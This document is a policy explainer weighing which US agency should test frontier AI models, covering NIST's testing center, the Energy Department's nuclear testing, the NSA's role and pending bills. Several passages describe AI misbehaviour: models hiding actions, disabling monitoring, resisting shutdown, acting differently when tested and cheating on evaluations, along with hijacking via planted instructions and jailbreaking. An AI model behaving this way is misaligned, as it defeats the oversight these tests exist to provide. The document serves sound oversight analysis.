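# Which US federal agency should test frontier AI models

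## What federal testing involves and who does it now

United States government staff, and experts they bring in, test the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) for abilities that could endanger the public, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Where they can, they test a model before its developer releases it (pre-deployment testing). This testing began under the Biden administration, and Congress has never decided which agency should do it. A small center in the Commerce Department now leads the unclassified work. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking, hacking and cyber-defense agency, has had the deciding role in a separate, classified assessment of models' cyberattack abilities. Members of both parties have proposed other arrangements, some of which include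 a new regulator.

### What a government evaluation consists of

An evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers first need access to the model. The strongest American models run on computers their developers control, so outside testers can get access before release only if the company agrees. The Commerce center relies on voluntary agreements for this access. The agreements it announced in May 2026 allow testing before and after release, along with related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

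Test results depend on what kind of access the tester has. A tester who has only the public product measures the model together with its safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that stop it from answering dangerous questions. Testing a version without those safeguards shows what someone who stole the model or got around the safeguards could get from it. Open-weight models require no access agreement, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The Commerce center assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without such an agreement.

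Testers have two main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, experts try any means they can think of to make the model do harm. How well each method works depends on the hazard.

Cyber ability is the easiest to score. The tester gives the model a program with a known flaw, or a mock company network, and records whether it breaks in. In biology and chemistry, testers cannot let the model go as far as producing a weapon, so specialists ask it the questions a weapon-maker would face and judge whether its answers would help a person more than a textbook or search engine would. Nuclear testing has the same difficulty and also a legal one. Much of the knowledge needed to grade the answers is Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and only people with the right clearance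 may handle it.

Loss of control is a different hazard because the concern is the model's own conduct, and there may be no malicious user. Testers typically give the model a goal and tools in a simulated workplace, then watch whether it hides its actions, disables its monitoring or resists shutdown. These tests are hard to interpret because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Scores in any field can also mislead if the model finds a shortcut to the answer, a problem common enough that the Commerce center has published a research post on cheating in evaluations.

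Federal coverage of these hazards is uneven. NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks for unclassified testing. TRAINS, an interagency taskforce that the center leads, adds radiological and nuclear security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Neither list names loss of control, but both are open-ended and staff may well test for it.

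The final step is to report the results to someone who can act on them. A developer can delay a release or add safeguards, officials can repair government networks before attackers get the same tool, and businesses can avoid an unsafe product. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited the center's published findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how reports help businesses do this (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wrote because of press reports that the center had been told to stop publishing.

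### Three jobs that the debate runs together

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, draws a useful comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyzes and publishes the data, and sets national standards. One agency therefore writes the standard, runs the test and decides what happens as a result. In AI, those three jobs are split among different bodies, and hardly any body has the job of deciding what happens after a test.

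Writing the standard means deciding what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts as too dangerous. This mostly takes expertise in measurement science and agreement among companies and researchers on a common method. Running the test takes computing power, people who understand both AI and the hazard being tested, and in some fields security clearances. Deciding how to act on the result takes legal authority, for instance to hold back a release, and someone who will answer for the decision to Congress and the courts.

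The Commerce center does part of the first job by helping industry write voluntary standards, and it does the second within limits by leading unclassified evaluations. It has no power over the third, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a virtue when he described his plans for the center in May 2025. He said people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

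Three bills before Congress in December 2026 divide the jobs differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models themselves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organizations, so Commerce would house the regulator but not run the tests.

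The choice of agency depends on the job, because these jobs call for different strengths. Expertise in nuclear weapons is a good reason to have an agency test models for nuclear risks, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether a company may sell a chatbot.

### The candidates

The Commerce Department's claim to the testing role is based on the center, which already has agreements with leading developers. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which does not regulate.

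The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, research sites run mostly by contractors. Some of them design and maintain nuclear weapons under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The laboratories also have some of the government's largest computers.

The intelligence and defense agencies, led by the NSA, know how real attackers work and can test models against classified information. The NSA's role in AI testing is the newest and narrowest of the existing ones, covering only cyber capabilities.

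A new regulator is the only candidate that does not yet exist. Its backers want it to have the authority to make binding decisions. The current bills would place it within the Commerce Department, like the first candidate, but its powers would be quite different from NIST's.

### How the Commerce center got its names

The center has had three names in about three years.

- **2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30. Axios traces the AI Safety Institute, the center's first form, to that order.
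- **2024.** The institute made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On November 20 it announced TRAINS.
- **January 20, 2025.** President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute survived.
- **June 2025.** Lutnick refounded it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **May 2026.** CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form.
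- **June 2, 2026.** Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which set up classified cyber benchmarking and voluntary early government access to frontier models.
- **September 29, 2026.** Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- **By October 12, 2026.** The center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

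The center's first name change, which replaced "safety" with "innovation," was a statement of policy. Axios had reported an expected shift from AI safety toward speeding up AI. The center continued testing, and by May 2026 it had agreements with more companies than before.

The second name change had little to do with the center itself. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the September order adopted the new term because it recognizes "the continuously advancing technological frontier" and better captures the technology's promise. Trump put it more simply on December 4, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his remarks and reports that some agencies still use the old term. CAISSI's duties of coordinating with other agencies and representing American interests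 abroad match those in the 2025 plan almost word for word, so the new name is weak evidence that the center's mission has changed.

In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the arrangement holds, officials will direct the center from the White House, although it will formally sit elsewhere in the government.

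### The 2024 Senate framework

Congress first received a list of options for where to house federal testing on April 16, 2024, the date on *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office. Republican Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and independent Angus King sent it with a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, Romney called it a starting point for discussion, and the senators asked for public comments within about a month.

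The plan went well beyond testing. It covered future models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and were either broadly capable or meant for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Sellers of computing power would report large purchases. Developers would notify an "oversight entity" before training such a model, and the model would have to be evaluated and licensed before release. Evaluators would check only whether it had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Low-risk models could be licensed for open release, and riskier ones only for vetted customers or limited public use.

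The senators left open who the oversight entity should be. The text, in AGORA's copy of *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists four options:

| Possible home | What the senators wrote in its favor |
|---|---|
| A new interagency coordinating body | It could draw on specialists in each field while keeping the main agencies in communication. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. |
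| Department of Commerce | It could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control arm. |
| Department of Energy | It has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has deep experience with restricted data, classified information and national security. |
| A new agency | Frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within the jurisdiction of existing agencies. |

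Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted a staff of skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend the security specialists.

The senators' reasons are brief and address different questions. Those for choosing Energy concern its ability to run tests and keep secrets. The argument for a new agency is about jurisdiction, which bears on who should decide. The senators named two bureaus within Commerce but said almost nothing about why they would do the work well. The pairing may reflect NIST's ability to measure and the export-control bureau's experience enforcing rules against companies. The senators did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

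Three of today's four candidates were among the options the senators listed in 2024. A presidential order added the fourth, the NSA, two years later, without a vote in Congress. The interagency body is now a less likely candidate for the whole task, although TRAINS does some of the coordination the senators had in mind.

The senators' framework also had a gap, because all four of its risks involve misuse. In MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked the senators to add the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The gap affects the choice of agency, because expertise in weapons does not by itself equip an agency to test for loss of control.

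### Testing is still voluntary

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release. EO 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

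The most recent change adds private testers. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On December 3, the heads of his AI task force and company leaders set the pact's first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the pact a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay could take over some of the testing, but the accord gives no federal agency the power to require a test.

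Testing is voluntary by law, but developers face pressure to agree to it because they have reason to wonder how the White House would respond to a refusal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would bar the sale of any advanced model without approval, would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach.

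## The case for the Commerce Department and NIST

The case for Commerce rests on NIST, and specifically on the testing center inside it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, backs the center, and two House members drafted a bill in June 2026 to establish it in law. The argument is that testing a model is a measurement problem, which NIST understands, and that companies will show more to an agency that cannot punish them. The center also has a head start of about two years, and its interests extend beyond weapons and hacking.

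### A measurement agency's methods

NIST, founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, helps people measure the same thing in the same way, so that two laboratories, or a buyer and a seller, can trust each other's numbers. AI testing badly needs this consistency, because two testers can score the same model differently if one allows it more attempts or gives it better tools. A model can also do well on a published test because the questions were in its training data. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, quotes Chris Fall, director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

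One remedy for leaked questions is to keep the test data hidden. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a platform built on that principle, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Some participants supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and others supply models, as NIST's *AITE Overview* explains. NIST runs the models on the hidden data, scores them all the same way and posts the results with the names of the organizations that submitted them. There are three tasks so far:

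- helping to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons (641 trials);
- curating variants in the human genome (10,000 trials);
- recognizing public safety events in images (3,000 trials).

AITE is better evidence of NIST's skill at testing than of its readiness to test for catastrophic risks. A different NIST division runs it, none of the tasks measures a dangerous ability, and the overview's list of models contains only an example entry. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expected an embarrassing score could decline to take part.

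NIST has also drafted a general guide to designing AI tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took public comments on it from August to October. The guide sets out a four-stage method in which an organization decides what it wants to know about an AI system, then assembles tests that produce data on those points. The method suits many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. But each organization sets its own objectives, so the guide does not define which results should count as too dangerous for a frontier model.

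### What the center has tested

The center has had testing agreements with developers since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the May 2026 round brought the number of companies to five. By May 5 the center, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST reports that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

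These handovers are the best evidence for the argument about trust. A frontier model without its safeguards is one of the most sensitive things a developer has. A leak would be dangerous, and a record of what the model did could hurt the company in court. Developers have nonetheless given such models to an agency that cannot fine them. They might also give them to a regulator, but this is untested because no federal regulator has yet had the power to demand them.

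The center's best-known public work concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a September 2025 report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

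CAISI also tested how vulnerable the models were to hijacking and jailbreaking. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model drops its refusals. DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to both than the American models, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Even so, Digital Watch notes, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Findings like CAISI's matter to a business choosing a model, and CAISI needed no secret information to produce them.

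In the second evaluation, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) combines scores from several benchmarks into an overall measure of capability and compares the best public American and Chinese models over time. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier on that measure. A single figure is convenient for officials, but it depends on which benchmarks the testers include and how they combine them.

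Both evaluations were of models with published weights, so they show that the center is skilled at testing, but not that it can get access to unreleased models. Its work under the company agreements shows that it can, but the May announcement gives only the number of evaluations, not their results. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the center has tested unreleased American models.

### A chemistry test built with a private company

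DualChem is the first benchmark from the center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale released the benchmark on October 28, 2026, after the center had become CAISSI. The government chose to start with chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

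Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 more ambiguous questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale is withholding the data so that developers cannot train on it.

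Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

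DualChem measures the danger only indirectly, because a high score does not show that a beginner could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. But it shows how the center can do more with a small staff, by choosing the hazard and leaving much of the benchmark's construction to a contractor or research partner. The drawbacks are that the first benchmark took about 20 months to appear and that Scale has a commercial interest in the government wanting more of them. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the work in any field the government cares about, while leaving the policy decisions to officials.

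### Why OpenAI chose the center

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed EO 14409, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law that would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) describes this as a preference for civilian scientists over the NSA, the White House's choice.

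OpenAI's main reason is that much of what a testing system needs already exists. Developers work with CAISI on pre-deployment testing, and the government has assets that no company can copy, such as classified intelligence, weapons specialists and secure computers. Under OpenAI's plan, other agencies would lend their people and data to CAISI, which would still do the testing. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. This problem falls outside any weapons program, and the company calls it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

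Under the plan, Congress would first make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and have its director report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

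OpenAI has an obvious interest in this design, under which its models would be tested but it would still control their release. The practical obstacles are also larger than the plan suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a commentary on the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in which Khan (2026) points out that sharing weapons data with Commerce would require clearances and channels between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form. The company agreements permit classified testing, but they do not oblige other agencies to share their secrets.

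### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two House proposals from the summer of 2026 would put AI oversight in the Commerce Department, but they treat the center very differently. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft dated June 2 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte also sponsored the second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22.

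| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the Commerce testing center | Evaluates models and licenses private verifiers | None stated |
| Official in charge | A director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | An Under Secretary for AI Security chosen by the Secretary |
| Frontier developers that must hire a verifier | Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
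| Power to halt a model | None for the center | The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Expiry | The center's mandate ends after three years | No end date |

The June draft would give CAISI a legal mandate and 27 duties. The center would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, develop testing methods and examine safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It would also work on detecting AI-generated content, help develop standards for health care and agriculture, and list occupations that need more training. Supporters want a civilian agency to have this wide remit because a model that gives unreliable medical advice can do harm without threatening national security. But the center could have too few staff for so many duties. Khan warned that the jobs on OpenAI's shorter list were scientifically immature and would compete for the same few experts,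 and that warning applies here too.

The center's own evaluations would still rely on public information or on what companies volunteered, but large developers would have to hire private, independent verification organizations. The center would license these verifiers, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and refer violations by developers to the Attorney General. It could revoke a license if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft would also have NIST and the Energy Department set up shared AI testing facilities with the national laboratories, which would usually be reimbursed for their help.

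Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act mentioned neither the center nor NIST and instead gave the licensing to the new Under Secretary. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would get a developer to correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

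Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order for 90 days. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

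The verifiers' work would be closer to an audit than to the center's evaluations. The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Verifiers could run their own tests, and the bill requires applicants to name their benchmarks, but verifiers could also rely heavily on the company's results. If the Under Secretary doubted a finding, the Under Secretary could order a further assessment by a verifier. No federal office would be responsible for testing the model itself. The bill therefore supports giving Commerce the decisions, but it makes no use of NIST's main qualification, its skill in measurement.

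An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would also have let Commerce block the deployment of a frontier model that lacked adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear misuse. A new AI Safety Review Office in the department would have held that power. The four senators behind the 2024 framework introduced the bill that December with Democrat Maggie Hassan, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

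### A tester that cannot compel

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can withdraw, hand over a model too late for proper testing, or ignore the results, and NIST cannot penalize it for doing so.

Supporters reply that Congress can require developers to submit models without making the tester a regulator, as OpenAI proposes. Khan doubts that this would achieve much, arguing that if the evaluator cannot withhold permission, the result is a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Publicity and lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company over ordinary failures, but they are little use against a catastrophe because a judgment against the developer would not undo it.

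The deadline in OpenAI's plan makes the problem worse, because developers could release untested models when the center was overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems the better rule, because it would protect companies from indefinite delay without rewarding them for the government's lack of staff.

The House texts would instead make testing compulsory through private verifiers, but few organizations are qualified to do the work. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days to write the licensing rules and up to a year after the first suitable license before developers had to hire anyone, so assessments might not start until well over a year after passage. Khan notes that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker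 to organize and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. These advantages are a reason to build up the center, although they would apply equally to government testers in another department.

### Can a standards body enforce?

Giving NIST the power to punish companies would answer the complaint that it cannot compel them, but could undermine its other work. Companies help NIST write voluntary standards and tell its staff how their products fail. If the same staff could use those admissions to seek a fine, company lawyers would have reason to limit what engineers disclosed. Companies would also have more reason to fight over the wording of a test, since a small change could decide whether they had broken the law. Losing their cooperation might also damage NIST's work outside AI.

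The June draft is meant to prevent this. Information that companies gave the center would be exempt from public-records requests, and the center could not publish it without their consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the activity it describes. But this ban covers information from the same subsection that would have the center license verifiers, read their audits and refer matters for enforcement. Read literally, the ban could prevent the government from acting on an audit that the center had reviewed. Congress would have to fix the wording or separate audit information from the other information that companies give the center.

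A cleaner solution is to have NIST test the models and another part of Commerce enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act would allow this. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to a risk, a technical assessment using them would have to come before the finding that supports a final order against a model. The center could write those methods and run the tests, although the bill does not assign it either task. Companies might still worry about what information the two offices shared, since both would answer to the same secretary. The separation would be more convincing if the law specified which test results the enforcement office could see.

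The danger of combining testing and enforcement in one agency can be exaggerated, since the federal car-safety agency does both. The objection to combining them is stronger for NIST than for testing agencies in general, because NIST depends on voluntary cooperation in many other fields.

### A department that promotes the industry

Commerce exists in large part to help American companies grow and sell abroad. The June draft would add that aim to the center's purposes, which would include promoting American leadership in AI and faster adoption of it, as well as measuring national-security risks. An official who had to do both might hesitate to publish a damaging report on a leading American model.

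The DeepSeek work shows why critics might worry. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* ranks the Chinese models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption measures commercial success, and a department that promotes exports has an interest in American models doing well on it. This doesn't make the security findings wrong, and other researchers can test the DeepSeek models themselves because the weights are public. They can't check the center's work on unreleased American models this way.

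Supporters can answer that honest testing helps sales, since customers have more reason to buy a product that a credible outsider has examined. This argument holds only if the tester will also publish unfavorable results about American products, and by June 2026 the center's freedom to publish anything was in doubt. Relying on the companies' expertise carries a subtler risk. Khan warns that a public body using standards shaped by industry would lend the government's credibility to industry's preferences. The proposed protections are published methods, outside validation, final control of the text by public officials, and conflict-of-interest rules for staff who come from the companies. Any federal tester would need most of these, but a department whose other duties favor the industry needs them more.

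### A center without a statute

CAISI's weakest point is its legal footing. Secretary Lutnick refounded the center in 2025 by his own decision, and a later secretary could reorganize or close it in the same way. Its agreements with companies offer limited protection, because it has already rewritten those with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. This insecurity makes it hard for CAISI to assure developers that their secrets will stay at the center, or scientists that their jobs will last.

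OpenAI asks Congress to make the center permanent by law, but neither House proposal would do so. The June draft would have given it a mandate for only three years, less than a presidential term, and the FRONTIER Act would leave its future to the Secretary of Commerce.

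## The case for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The Department of Energy's claim to part of the testing work begins with a statute, which the Commerce center lacks. The Atomic Energy Act puts the department in charge of nuclear weapons information, and no one can properly test what an AI model can reveal about building a bomb without that information. The Biden administration therefore had the department lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks. In 2025 two senators proposed a much larger program in which the department would test frontier models for many kinds of danger, including loss of control. The main dispute is over how much the department's experience with weapons would help it test for non-nuclear dangers.

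### What the laboratories have

The department oversees 17 national laboratories. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never became law, put the number of scientists and engineers there at more than 40,000. Fu (2023), testifying for the department before a House committee, gave a figure of over 70,000, including support staff. Staff in the weapons programs already have security clearances, which can take a new hire many months to get. They also work at guarded sites, on computers with no connection to the internet. The Commerce center would have to borrow such facilities or build its own.

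Some of the laboratories' computers are among the largest in the world. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was the first American exascale machine, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reported plans for two more, at the Argonne and Livermore laboratories. Size matters less for testing than for training, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than creating it. For testing models for nuclear risks, it matters more that the department has computers on which staff may lawfully handle weapons secrets.

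The laboratories also have long practice in assessing nuclear weapons without detonating them. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and since then the department has used simulations, smaller experiments and inspections of aging parts to decide whether the weapons still work. NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency, has run this work since 2000. AI testers have a similar problem, because they must estimate whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and they can't let anyone try it to find out.

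The comparison has limits. Weapons scientists understand the physics well and can check their simulations against records of more than 1,000 past explosions. AI testers have no such record and no comparable theory of how a model will behave. The laboratories' working habits are more likely to carry over to AI testing than their methods. Los Alamos and Livermore, for example, review each other's weapons work, so each has a chance to catch the other's confident mistakes.

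Department officials sought a testing role before Congress had a bill to give them one. In 2023, Deputy Secretary David Turk told senators that the department could develop ways to assess and red-team AI models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). A sponsor of the 2024 bill argued that using existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money and let the government move quickly, according to MeriTalk's *New Senate Bill Aims to Advance AI at Energy Dept*.

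### Why a nuclear test needs secret answers

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The law treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. A private physicist could therefore produce Restricted Data without seeing a government file, and a chatbot might too.

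A test of a model's weapons knowledge would go roughly like this:

1. A specialist writes questions about the steps that would give a bomb-maker the most trouble. Knowing which steps those are can itself be secret.
2. The model answers. It may be fluent and wrong, or repeat a mistake from the public literature.
3. A grader decides whether the answer would help. A physicist without a clearance can reject an answer that breaks the laws of physics, but may be unable to tell which of two plausible answers describes a working weapon. That takes someone who knows the secret answer.
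4. The grader records the score. Marking an answer correct confirms a secret, so the score sheet needs the same protection as the answer key.
5. Officials tell the developer what to fix, in words that do not give the secret away.

A developer cannot do the third and fourth steps alone, because its staff are not allowed to hold Restricted Data without a clearance and an official need for it. Even if a few employees got clearances and read the material in a secure room, they could not take it back to the office to build a filter. Without the classified data to check against, a company could block ordinary physics coursework while letting a correct and dangerous detail through.

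This reasoning shows that the department has to take part in nuclear testing, but not that it has to run the rest of the program. Commerce staff might even be able to organize the nuclear part and have cleared scientists do the grading.

AI may also add less to nuclear danger than to other dangers. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, argues that physical barriers and mature security limit the nuclear risk from AI in a way they do not in biology or hacking. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which an AI model cannot supply. Experts the Forum consulted suggested avoiding the secrecy problem by studying the security of nuclear sites and materials instead of weapon design. That is a sensible subject for companies, but it leaves weapon design to the government. The department's legal claim is therefore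 strongest in an area where AI may add less risk.

### Orders that gave the department a role

President Biden gave the department its first broad testing duties in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 required it to build tools and testbeds for judging whether AI output could create nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order also covered nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries and groups from getting nuclear weapons.

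A year later Biden divided the work more precisely in National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, 2024). Commerce would lead voluntary, unclassified testing for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomous-system risks, while Energy would lead on nuclear risk. NNSA had 120 days to start developing rapid, systematic tests that could use Restricted Data, and Energy was to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers would evaluate each model largely as received and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more dangerous.

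Biden also gave the department 270 days to set up a pilot project that would use its secure facilities for classified chemical and biological tests. In a release, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the department described its role in those fields as coordinating assessments across the government, a smaller role than its lead on nuclear risk.

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025 and replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum gives the department several supporting jobs, such as helping companies secure their models, which may include joint red-team exercises. Its public text does not direct the department to test frontier models for nuclear risk, but a classified annex, due within 90 days, could.

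On an undated web page, *AI*, the Department of Energy still describes itself as the government's lead tester for nuclear and radiological risk. Even without a presidential order, NNSA can keep testing models that companies offer it. But there is no longer a public rule that sets a deadline for the tests or requires a yearly report on them, as the 2024 memorandum did.

### What NNSA did with Anthropic

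The department's best-documented AI testing is its work with Anthropic. In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of this, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It has to separate possible weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA could not share the secrets behind its judgments, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic describes a process that required neither. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier,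 made up test prompts based on NNSA's examples, and sent the results back. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

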